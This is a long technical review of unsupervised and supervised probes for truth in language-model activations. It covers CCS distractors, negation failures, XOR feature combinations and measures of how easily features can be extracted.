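### Surface distractors and distractors that need understanding

A probe can detect the single word "Banana" whatever the rest of the text says. Alice's implied answer is not written in the text, so to represent it the model must identify the topic, recall that Alice avoids companies, and reverse the answer if the rule applies. The stated opinion falls between these two in difficulty, because a probe might follow it either by comparing two words or by using a representation of what Alice thinks.

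The distractor words "Banana" and "Shed" are enough to refute the claim that the CCS loss leads a probe to semantic content, since which of the two words follows the answer has nothing to do with what the review says. But a better method might exclude them fairly easily, for example by requiring the same answer when the text is paraphrased. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to avoid such trivial distractors and are more worried about simulated beliefs. Their closest example is Alice's implied opinion, but that experiment also has the weakest results, with an effect on about half the probes for one method on one model.

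Even with this distractor, the model could reproduce Alice's answers about companies without representing her politics or her reasons. The prompt includes an explicit statement that she won't say "Company" in the next example, so the model could just reject the option with that label. It would still have to use the opening text, since the default prompt contains the same options and did not produce the effect.

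The same group's failed search for the views of people with a political stance, described above, used statements that implied the stance but did not spell out a rule like Alice's. The group thought it likely that there was no robust direction to find, and moderately likely that Chinchilla was too weak to detect the pattern or that the code had a bug, though they had checked the code enough to expect to have found any obvious bug. The probes had also generalised badly from the training statements to those used to work out what the probes had learned, which alone might explain the failure.

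The null result is only weak evidence against the idea that probes pick up simulated worldviews, because so many things could have gone wrong in the experiment. But it leaves that idea without experimental support here. Across the experiments on Chinchilla, the effect weakened as the opinion became less explicit. Every unsupervised method followed Alice when she stated her answer, roughly half the CCS probes did when the prompt gave a rule, and none clearly followed a political group when the text only hinted at its views. One would expect this trend if the probes depend on how strongly the text marks a feature, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

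### Sentences and their negations

In the experiment described earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann did not add a distractor, but negation acted as one, and their CCS probes learned to detect it despite normalisation. Burns and colleagues had mostly used long, structured prompts, but Levinstein and Herrmann used short contrast pairs, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Some pairs were about science and others about companies.

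Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of settings on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. The loss was consistently low, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. The detailed results come from the probes with a hidden layer of 100 units:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output for plain sentences | Average output for negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
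| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probes gave nearly every plain sentence a value close to 1 and nearly every negated sentence a value close to 0. A probe that detected only negation would always accept the plain sentence, so it would be right whenever the plain sentence was true. About half of the plain sentences were true, so accuracy in the mid-50s is roughly what such a probe would get.

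The probe at layer 52 learned some other property, which Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify but which had almost nothing to do with truth. Its low loss means that most of its outputs must have been close to 0 or 1 and opposite within each pair, so an average of 0.389 implies that it classified the plain sentence as true in about 39% of the pairs. Hiding the word "not" more thoroughly might therefore not have been enough to make CCS find truth.

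What these results show about CCS depends on whether truth was readable from the activations. Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes did not do much better than CCS. Even after training with labels on all the plain sentences and one set of negated ones, they classified the other negated set with only 53–63% accuracy. They might have done better with labelled examples from the set they were tested on. Still, their low accuracy raises the possibility that CCS missed truth because LLaMA 30b did not represent it in a form that covers both plain and negated sentences.

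Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that such failures come from the model, not the probe. They trained four kinds of simple supervised probe on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, for six topics including cities, animals and inventors. The probes generalised on no topics with Llama 2 7B, four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. The trend is clear, but the standard was lenient, because any AUROC above chance (0.5) counted as success.

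Results also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, probes trained on plain facts at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated facts, where guessing would give about 0.5. The probes ranked almost every false negated sentence above almost every true one, as they would if they scored the underlying claim and ignored the word "not". The same kind of probe generalised well in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only layers near the end of LLaMA 30b, so their results don't show what they would have found in the middle.

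The choice of sentences can also solve part of the problem. Schouten and Bloem used four versions of each statement about a city, naming the right or the wrong country, with and without a negation. They applied their measure of relative consistency to all four versions together, using activations from the middle of Llama 2 7B. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second showed whether the claim was true before negation, and the third showed whether the sentence contained a negation. So an unsupervised method can find truth across plain and negated sentences, even in the smallest model that Bao and colleagues tested. However, the researchers had built a dataset in which truth and negation varied separately, and CCS is usually used without that advantage.

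The negation test is weak evidence that CCS selects an easy feature over truth, because truth may have been hard for any probe to extract from those layers.

### Whether the distractors are too artificial

One objection is that people using CCS can avoid adding random words or opinionated characters to their prompts. On this view, the experiments show that a determined person can break CCS, as they could most methods, but provide little evidence about how it behaves on ordinary questions. Burns and colleagues succeeded with CCS on several unmodified datasets, which supports this objection, since something like truth was evidently the easiest feature to extract there.

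Farquhar and colleagues answer that people don't always know what patterns their data contain. For example, questions might all begin with either "What" or "Why". More seriously, the words people use to describe a subject might reflect a mistake that nobody has noticed, and the probe might find a feature based on that mistake. An experimenter has to add a known distractor to check whether a probe learned it. This artificial feature stands in for an unknown one, so the objection becomes a question about how common strong unknown features are.

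Some competing features have turned up by accident. Nobody designed the negation test to distract a probe. The probes on T5-11B were not meant to learn whether a text was about a company, but they did so with the default prompt too, probably because half of the texts were about companies. The sentiment that Schouten and Bloem found in COPA is the clearest case, because the dataset was unmodified and had been in use for years. They discovered it by reading the items with the most extreme values along the top direction. One of these items gives two possible causes of a woman's restraining order against a man, that he called her and that he stalked her. Items with values near zero, such as one about whether a mother picks up a crying baby or the baby crawls to her, lacked this contrast between good and bad events.

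The COPA results also suggest that a user could notice signs of some distractors without labels. On Amazon reviews, one direction had a much stronger contrast than all the others. On COPA, two directions stood out, and on SNLI the contrast was spread over many. The datasets with this more even spread were the ones where CCS's results depended on the random start. A user who saw such a spread would have reason to distrust the probe, but a single strong direction could still represent something other than truth.

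These examples show that distractors occur in real data, but three are too few to estimate how often. Canavan and colleagues later tested features that are more likely to compete with truth in practice, such as political leaning. They describe most of their datasets as significantly more realistic than those of Farquhar and colleagues.

Artificial distractors make this failure easier to detect than many natural ones would. "Banana", "Shed" and Alice's stated opinions were assigned at random, so a probe that learned them scored about 50%, and anyone with labels could see that it had failed. Many natural distractors agree with the truth most of the time. If common opinion is correct on 90% of the questions in a test set, a probe that has learned common opinion will score 90%, and its errors will be on the questions that people get wrong.

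## Experiments on how combinations of features are stored in activations

When Farquhar and colleagues presented their experiments online, Samuel Marks, who also studies how language models represent truth, doubted that the "Banana" result was possible. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give both halves the same output. The CCS loss is 2 when both outputs are 1, and it is 1 when both are 0. With "Banana" and "Shed" equally common, the average loss would be 1.5. A constant output can reach a loss of 0.2, so training should not settle on a probe that detects "Banana".

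Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe detects the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, the word "Banana" and the negative answer.

| End of the text | "Banana" | Negative answer | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative, Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| positive, Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative, Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The values are opposite within each pair, so the loss is zero. This is the probe from the first theorem, with "Banana" as the arbitrary rule that sets its answers.

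An earlier suggestion in the same discussion was that the probe combines "Banana" with the truth of the text. That combination also has zero loss, but it gives the right answer for every Shed review and the wrong one for every Banana review, so the probe would score about 50% on both the sentiment and the added word. This may be why some CCS probes on Chinchilla seemed to have found neither feature, although a probe that had learned nothing would get the same scores.

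Normalisation does not remove this XOR, because the XOR is true equally often after "positive" and after "negative". Shah expected that without normalisation, CCS would have learned the answer word in nearly all of the experiments.

Truth in a contrast pair is also an XOR with the answer word. If we replace "ends in Banana" in the table with "the review is positive", the last column shows whether the text is true. A positive review makes "positive" true and "negative" false, and a negative review does the reverse. Normalisation therefore can't remove every XOR with the answer word and still keep truth. Shah saw no obvious way to fix the problem with more normalisation.

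This changes which features determine the top principal component of the differences. Whatever the two halves share cancels out, so the component depends on whether "sentiment XOR answer" varies more than "Banana XOR answer", not on how strongly the activations represent sentiment by itself.

### Marks's tests of meaningless combinations

Shah's explanation works only if a linear probe can detect the XOR, which is impossible if the probe has only the two original features as inputs. Let a and b each be 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose that w₁a + w₂b + c is positive when exactly one feature is present and negative otherwise. Then w₁ + c and w₂ + c are both positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, is positive. But c and w₁ + w₂ + c are both negative and add up to the same sum, so it would also have to be negative.

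XOR and its opposite are the only two of the 16 yes-or-no functions of a and b that a weighted sum cannot compute. The best substitute is "a or b", which matches XOR in three of the four cases. The baseline for an XOR probe is therefore 75% when all four cases are equally common. A probe can do much better only if the activations also vary along some direction according to the XOR.

Shah thought that language models often have such a direction and had seen it in unpublished plots of principal components. Marks found this implausible as a general claim and tried to refute it, but reported in January 2024 that Shah was right.

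Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and roughly 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations. Half of the statements and their negations began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Three features therefore varied separately: the name, the presence of "not", and whether the statement was true. Marks recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop, trained supervised linear probes on 80% of the data, and tested them on the rest.

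The probes recovered all three features and their XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The most surprising case was "Alice XOR not", because it is hard to see why a model would need to represent whether a sentence has exactly one of those two words. Marks got similar results after moving the names to the end of the text, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

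In another test, Marks subtracted the average activation of the plain statements from each plain statement's activation and did the same for the negated ones, much as CCS normalisation does with the two answers. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect "Alice XOR not" and "not XOR true". This supports the main step in Shah's explanation, in a different model and with a probe trained on labels.

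The XOR was much less salient than the features it combined. The presence of "not" appeared along the first principal component and the name along the third, while "Alice XOR not" appeared only from about the sixth component onwards.

Marks also tested whether any network of this size and design would contain such combinations, by shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays. This destroyed what the model had learned but kept many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes on the shuffled model could still detect the name and "not", because a given word always enters the network as the same list of numbers. But their accuracy on "Alice XOR not" did not exceed 75%, so the high accuracy in the original model depended on training.

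Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below the 50% expected by chance, probably because the dataset was small and balanced. If five of ten statements about India are true and most of those five end up in the training set, most of the statements about India left for testing are false. A probe that associates "India" with truth then does worse than chance. Marks repeated the comparison with 10,000 texts to check for this problem. It does not undermine the main result, because it lowers test accuracy and the XOR probes scored close to 100%.

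### How an XOR can make a probe fail on new data

If XORs are as salient as other features, even supervised linear probes should often fail on new data. Suppose that *a* is truth and *b* is an unrelated feature, such as the text being about geography. The activation moves by +s along one direction when *a* is present and by −s when it is absent. It moves in the same way along a second direction for *b*, and by +t or −t along a third direction, at right angles to the first two, depending on *a* XOR *b*.

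Now train a probe for a on texts that all lack b. On these texts, the XOR is present exactly when a is, so the probe cannot tell the two apart. Subtracting the average activation of texts without a from the average of texts with a gives a direction proportional to (s, 0, t). A text with a lies at (s, −s, t), and its score along that direction is

s × s + 0 × (−s) + t × t = s² + t²

A text without feature a scores −(s² + t²), so the probe separates texts with a from texts without it well. When feature b is present, the XOR reverses, so a text with a lies at (s, s, −t) and scores s² − t², while a text without a scores −(s² − t²). The probe still works if s is larger than t, is at chance if they are equal, and gives reversed answers if t is larger.

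Random noise in the activations can make the probe less accurate even when s is larger. The next table gives the accuracy for s = 2 and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction.

| Size of the XOR (t) | Accuracy where b is absent | Accuracy where b is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 2.5 | 99.9% | 24.1% |

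A larger XOR makes the probe look better on data like its training data, while making it worse on the new data.

Real datasets differ in many ways at once. If k unrelated features are constant in training, each with an XOR of size t, and m of them change in the new data, the score becomes s² + (k − 2m)t², so each change lowers it by 2t². This matches Marks's observation that probes usually transfer to some extent and get gradually worse as the new data become less similar. The observation also suggests that most XORs are smaller than the features they combine, since otherwise probes would fail more often.

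Marks's own probes showed both outcomes. A truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements, which under the calculation means that "true XOR Alice" was small compared with truth. A probe trained on plain statements transferred poorly to negated ones, so "true XOR not" was not small compared with truth.

Marks concluded that training data should vary in every feature the model represents, even those unrelated to the feature of interest. Such data is hard to assemble. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* cites earlier work in which probes trained on one task transferred poorly, but training on more than 40 diverse datasets helped, as one would expect if variety stops a probe from relying on such combinations of features. Shah thought the problem was less novel, since a probe can always confuse two features that coincide in training, and expected the greater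 salience of basic features to prevent most failures.

That protection disappears when normalisation removes a basic feature, which is the same as setting s to zero. Suppose normalisation removes the direction for the answer word, and someone then trains a probe for that word only on texts that end in "Shed". The probe has to rely on the XOR, so its scores are t² on Shed texts and −t² on Banana texts. Shah therefore predicted accuracy near 0% on the Banana texts in a case like this, and near 100% without normalisation.

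### Truth and negation

Unlike "Alice XOR not", the XOR of truth and negation has a natural meaning. It is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed, which a model may well compute before it accounts for the "not". For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but the XOR is true because "Paris is in France" is true.

*Truth is Universal* found this combination in Llama 3 8B and several other models, and expressed the activations with the formula

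activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G represents whether the statement is true, and t_P represents whether the underlying claim, without any negation, is true. At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, a classifier that used t_P was accurate on plain statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no third major direction.

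A probe trained only on plain statements learns t_G + t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, its score on negated statements depends on the squared length of t_G minus that of t_P, as in the calculation above. This explains why earlier truth probes failed on negation. It also explains the reversed rankings that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found in early layers, where t_P must be longer than t_G.

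These results also show that logic alone cannot determine which features are basic. Truth, negation, and the underlying claim are each the XOR of the other two. Calling one of them basic requires evidence that the model computes it first, uses it more, or represents it more strongly than the others.

The consistency term in CCS can help here if each contrast pair is a plain statement and its negation. The two halves have opposite truth values but share the same underlying claim, so a probe for t_P has a high loss. When *Truth is Universal* trained CCS on such pairs, CCS averaged 82% accuracy on new topics, compared with 94–95% for two supervised methods, and its results varied more between training runs. But "Alice XOR not" also has opposite values in the two halves, so the consistency term would not exclude it.

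If a method uses salience but not consistency, its result can depend on the relative lengths of t_G and t_P. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of plain and negated statement pairs, each with one true and one false statement. The differences within pairs are then ±2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and ±2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the differences vary most along the longer of the two, so the method finds truth in layers where t_G is longer and the underlying claim in layers where t_P is longer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses the dominant direction of differences between true and false statements to study truth in 14 models, so the relative lengths of t_G and t_P matter there.

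t_G could still be a mixture itself. A commenter on *Truth is Universal* pointed out that a direction learned from English statements might combine truth with "true XOR French", and so fail on French text. Lennart Bürger, the paper's first author, agreed that nobody could rule this out for every change in the data, but noted, as evidence against it, that the direction still worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and role-played lies.

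### Why models would store such combinations

One explanation is that XORs arise by accident. A language model applies many nonlinear steps to high-dimensional activations, so some direction might happen to separate the cases. Marks's shuffled model is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Fabien Roger also tested it by passing artificial features through ten small random networks in sequence. A linear probe could read XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Roger thought language models often have such redundancy, but perhaps not enough.

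Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, explains more clearly how a useful computation can make XORs readable as a by-product. Newgas trained a small network with 100 inputs, only three of them active at a time, to compute whether both inputs in each possible pair were active. In the trained network, every neuron responded to every input with one of two weights, instead of different neurons handling different pairs. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to their weights on those inputs. Weighted sums of the four classes can produce any function of the two inputs, including XOR, which the network was not trained to compute.

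Replacing the first layer with random weights gave a similar pattern. This looks inconsistent with Marks's shuffled model, but the settings differ considerably. The toy network's neurons receive the inputs directly, whereas in the language model, information about "Alice" and "not" must first pass through many layers of shuffled weights to reach the full stop.

A commenter on Marks's results suggested that XORs come from interference between features. The model may compute "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, for example because attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, divide their capacity between the two words. A probe can use this difference to detect the XOR, even if the difference is small, as long as it is regular.

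Suppose feature a adds a vector v to the activation, or v + d when b is also present. Splitting this into the average effects of a and b and their interaction gives a direction for a of size about |v|/2 and an XOR direction of size |d|/4. If d is a tenth as long as v and at right angles to it, the XOR direction is about one twentieth as large as the direction for a. The XOR direction would then barely appear in the top principal components, but a probe could still read it if there were little noise along d.

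Marks thought the most likely explanation was instead that a trained model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the XOR, and the probe adds them up. For example, a model might represent "Michael Jordan" separately from the first name "Michael" and the surname "Jordan", which would help a probe read combinations of the two names. This is consistent with the results from the shuffled model, which computes nothing useful. But Marks found it hard to believe that such indirect signals would give nearly perfect accuracy for a pair as arbitrary as "Alice" and "not".

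Shah also proposed that the combinations are useful in themselves. If a model stores a, b and their XOR, later layers can obtain any yes-or-no function of a and b with a weighted sum. The XOR with "not" could help the model interpret negated sentences. Marks objected that other combinations, such as "true XOR banana", seem useless, so the model would have to compute XORs indiscriminately and then somehow stop before computing all the larger combinations. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs but about 10³⁰ combinations of any size. Shah answered that combinations of three or more features are less useful and less likely to arise by accident, so both explanations predict fewer of them.

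It is also unclear how widely language models store XORs. Another researcher ran a similar test on an unnamed model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes detected the name and the sentiment with more than 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on their XOR, an accuracy that a probe for "a or b" could match. The researcher had low confidence in this result. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, someone else found that probes for XORs beat 75% only at the last layer, at one point in training. These findings make it unlikely that every language model stores the XOR of every pair of features in a form that probes can read.

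### Why combined features are usually less salient

Interference and indirect signals would both produce faint XORs. But an XOR also tends to be less salient when a network has to compute it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed this by training small networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, which is their XOR. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Along the top two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

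Networks learn the easy feature first, which explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

The rest of the gap seems to come from the many ways of computing an XOR. A network can compute "X or Y, but not both", or it can compute "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately and combine them. These methods produce different activations, and a network can use a mixture of them. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance due to the four relevant inputs, the gap vanished. *Representation biases* (2025), a later paper by Lampinen and others, explains that the different solutions spread the variance over more dimensions, so less of it lies along the direction of the XOR.

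The pattern has exceptions. It weakened or reversed in some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Some image models represented shape more strongly than colour even though they learned colour faster. In transformers, the kind of network that language models use, simple features generally dominated near the output, but structural features such as the depth of nested brackets often dominated in the encoder. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the simpler feature is more salient at the layer they probe.

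Newgas's toy network suggests another reason why probes tend to rely on single features. To read one input, a probe needs squared weights on the four classes of neurons that add up to about 46, compared with about 267 to read the XOR of two inputs at the same scale. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, so a probe that could use either feature will normally rely more on the single input.

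None of these biases clearly favours truth over "Banana" in a contrast pair, because both features are XORs with the answer word. A defender of the semantic explanation could say that truth is more useful, so the model should represent it more strongly. Shah suggested that truth may be a basic feature for this reason, even though it is an XOR in form. The DBpedia results fit this idea, since the right answer was more salient than the added word, but on film reviews the added word was more salient.

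A feature's usefulness to a network can also differ from its salience in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues shifted their networks' activations along the direction of each feature, which changed the output for that feature and usually left the output for the other unchanged. A smaller shift was enough to change the output for the hard feature. That feature explained less of the variance, but the network relied on it fully to produce one of its two outputs. A language model could likewise rely heavily on truth even if some useless combination of features varied more.

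### Word combinations and the early success of CCS

Marks had long been puzzled that CCS worked at all on the small models of 2022, which seemed too weak to understand its long and awkward prompts. XORs between words could explain this. Suppose the activations contain the XOR of "awesome" in a review with "positive" in the answer, and similar XORs for "great", "boring" and other words. A probe could then add them up to compare the number of approving and disapproving words, reversing the sign when the answer is "negative".

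For a review with two approving words and one disapproving word, such a probe's total might be +1 after "positive" and −1 after "negative", so it would give the opposite outputs that the CCS loss rewards. The probe would often be right even if the model represented neither the review's overall sentiment nor whether the answer was true.

Marks's experiments make this explanation possible but do not show that the original probes worked this way. Counting approving words could explain the high accuracy on film and product reviews in the 2022 results, but not why probes trained on reviews also worked on quite different subjects. Reviews that express an opinion without the usual words, or use those words sarcastically, would provide a more direct test because the word count would not match the sentiment.

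## Measures of how easily a feature can be extracted

Testing the easiest-feature explanation requires measuring how easily features can be extracted before running the probe. If "salient" just means "whatever the probe found", the explanation fits any result, whether a CCS probe counts approving words or tracks truth. Canavan and colleagues, for example, infer from their methods' results that political leaning is more salient than factual correctness. They may be right, but the same results can't also be evidence that salience decides what a probe finds.

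All the available measures require labels for the features being compared. This is not a problem here, because the aim is to test an explanation on questions with known answers.

### Share of variance

One measure is how much of the variation in the activations a feature accounts for. Lampinen and colleagues predict each activation from the feature's value alone and compute

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (total variance)

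For a feature with two equally common values, the best prediction of a text's activation is the average over texts with the same value. If the two averages are a distance D apart, R² is D²/4 divided by the total variance. In the earlier example, activations were ±2 along A and ±1 along B, so the total variance was 5. The averages for A are 4 apart, so A's share of the variance is 4/5, or 80%, and B's is 20%. If other features add 95 to the total variance, the shares fall to 4% and 1%, but A's is still four times B's. A small share therefore doesn't mean that a probe will miss a feature, because the result depends on how large that share is relative to those of other features.

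Studies of truth in language models often use a related ratio, which divides the spread between the averages for true and false texts by the spread within each group. In the same example, the ratio is 4 for A and 0.25 for B. With groups of equal size, a ratio of r corresponds to a share of r/(1 + r), so both measures rank features within a layer in the same order. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* found that the accuracy of CCS also varies considerably by layer. Predicting what a probe will find therefore requires measuring the features at the layer the probe reads.

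For the same reason, the relevant quantity is the share of variance that a feature accounts for in the normalised differences within contrast pairs, not in the activations of single texts.

### Accuracy compared with random labels

A flexible probe can learn almost any set of labels, so high accuracy doesn't show that a feature is easy to extract. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing each probe with a second one that learns random labels. They used probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control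 task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer therefore raised accuracy on the real tags by just 0.1 points, while the probe's ability to memorise random tags rose by 21.6 points. Reducing the layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

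Control accuracy also reflects how easily a probe can recognise individual words, a possible distractor, because the probe must recognise each word to give it its random tag. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on real parts of speech in ELMo's second layer than in its first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Their control accuracy in the second layer was therefore 65.2%, six points lower than in the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage on the real task may come from easier access to word identity.

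Critics have questioned whether the control task is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag, so the best model for the control task just memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model learned 74.5% of the random tags. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

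A control works better when it targets a particular distractor. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the true labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they had learned more than position.

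Control tasks need adjustment before they can help with CCS. A probe can apply random labels it learned for words to a test set because words recur, but each question in a typical dataset appears only once. With random labels for questions, any probe's control accuracy would therefore be about 50%. A useful control would assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the topic of the question or a word in the review.

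### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine one person who has a set of activations with their labels, and another who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the first person must send for the second to recover every label.

If both people have a probe that gives the right label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1, so a label takes many more bits when the probe is confidently wrong than when it predicts well. But the second person doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

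The online code does this indirectly. The first person sends a small block of labels without any compression. Both people then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at texts t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block, from a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

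Suppose there are 800 texts and two features, A and B, each present in half of them. Probes for both features eventually reach 98% accuracy, but the probe for B needs more examples to get there. If each probe's confidence matches its accuracy, a probe that is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.15 bits on each correct prediction and 3.3 bits on each mistake, or 0.47 bits on average.

| Texts | Accuracy for A | Bits for A | Accuracy for B | Bits for B |
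|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 95% | 57 | 75% | 162 |
| 401–800 | 98% | 57 | 98% | 57 |
| Total | | 261 | | 416 |

The labels for B take about 1.6 times as many bits to send as the labels for A, although the two features look equally easy to extract if judged only by final accuracy. Sending either set of labels without a probe would take 800 bits.

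A second method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is the number of bits needed to send the labels, plus a penalty that grows as the trained weights depart from a distribution the sender and receiver agreed on in advance. A feature therefore has a longer code if reading it takes many precise weights. Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar results.

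"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" tested its method on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). By accuracy, the random tags were easier to extract, but their online code was 302,000 bits long, compared with 173,000 for the real tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

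Description length depends on the kind of probe, not only on the amount of information in the activations. Scrambling the activations in a complicated but reversible way would preserve all their information but make every feature harder to read. A linear probe is the natural choice for predicting the behaviour of CCS.

### Whether ease predicts which feature a learner uses

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how easily features could be decoded from two image networks before training. They made 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. A linear decoder could read colour best from the untrained networks' upper layers, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks on labels that two of the features predicted equally well, and the order stayed the same. Colour was much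 easier to decode than shape when those two predicted the label, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those two did.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen found that a network could rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable hard one. The small network received 32 binary inputs. The first half contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could compute, and the second half contained a hard feature, which required an XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched the label and tested the network on data where only one of the two features was informative. The network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

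Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) used description length to make a similar prediction in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They distinguished a target feature, which always determines the right label, from a spurious one, which usually accompanies it in training. They measured relative extractability by dividing the description length of the spurious feature by that of the target, so a higher ratio means the target is easier to extract compared with the spurious feature.

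They first trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was slightly above 1, and the network learned to ignore the 2s once 0.1% of the training sequences contained a 2 without the target. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001. The network then kept relying on the 2s even when a large share of the examples showed that this was wrong. (The code for that target took almost two bits per label, worse than using no probe at all, because probes trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.)

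Lovering and colleagues then trained existing language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that led the model to use the target almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the smaller this share tended to be, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

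These correlations are strong, but Lovering and colleagues computed description length by retraining the whole model, as they did in the main experiment, instead of training a probe on fixed activations. The measure was therefore close to what it predicted. The prediction could still have failed, because they measured the features separately and then made them compete. It remains uncertain how well a linear probe's description length would predict the results. They also note that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

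Changing a feature's strength is a better way to show causation. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which image models relied more on shape as researchers made a textured background more transparent. Farquhar and colleagues took a similar approach when they repeated Alice's opinion up to seven times, but they counted mentions and did not measure how strongly the activations represented the opinion.

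The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a target feature was present and negative text otherwise. During training, a spurious feature always accompanied the target. On test prompts that separated the two, the model earned more reward when the target was relatively easy to extract. Three harder targets needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model stopped following the spurious feature. The results apply only to runs in which the model learned the basic task, because Cruz and colleagues excluded the others.

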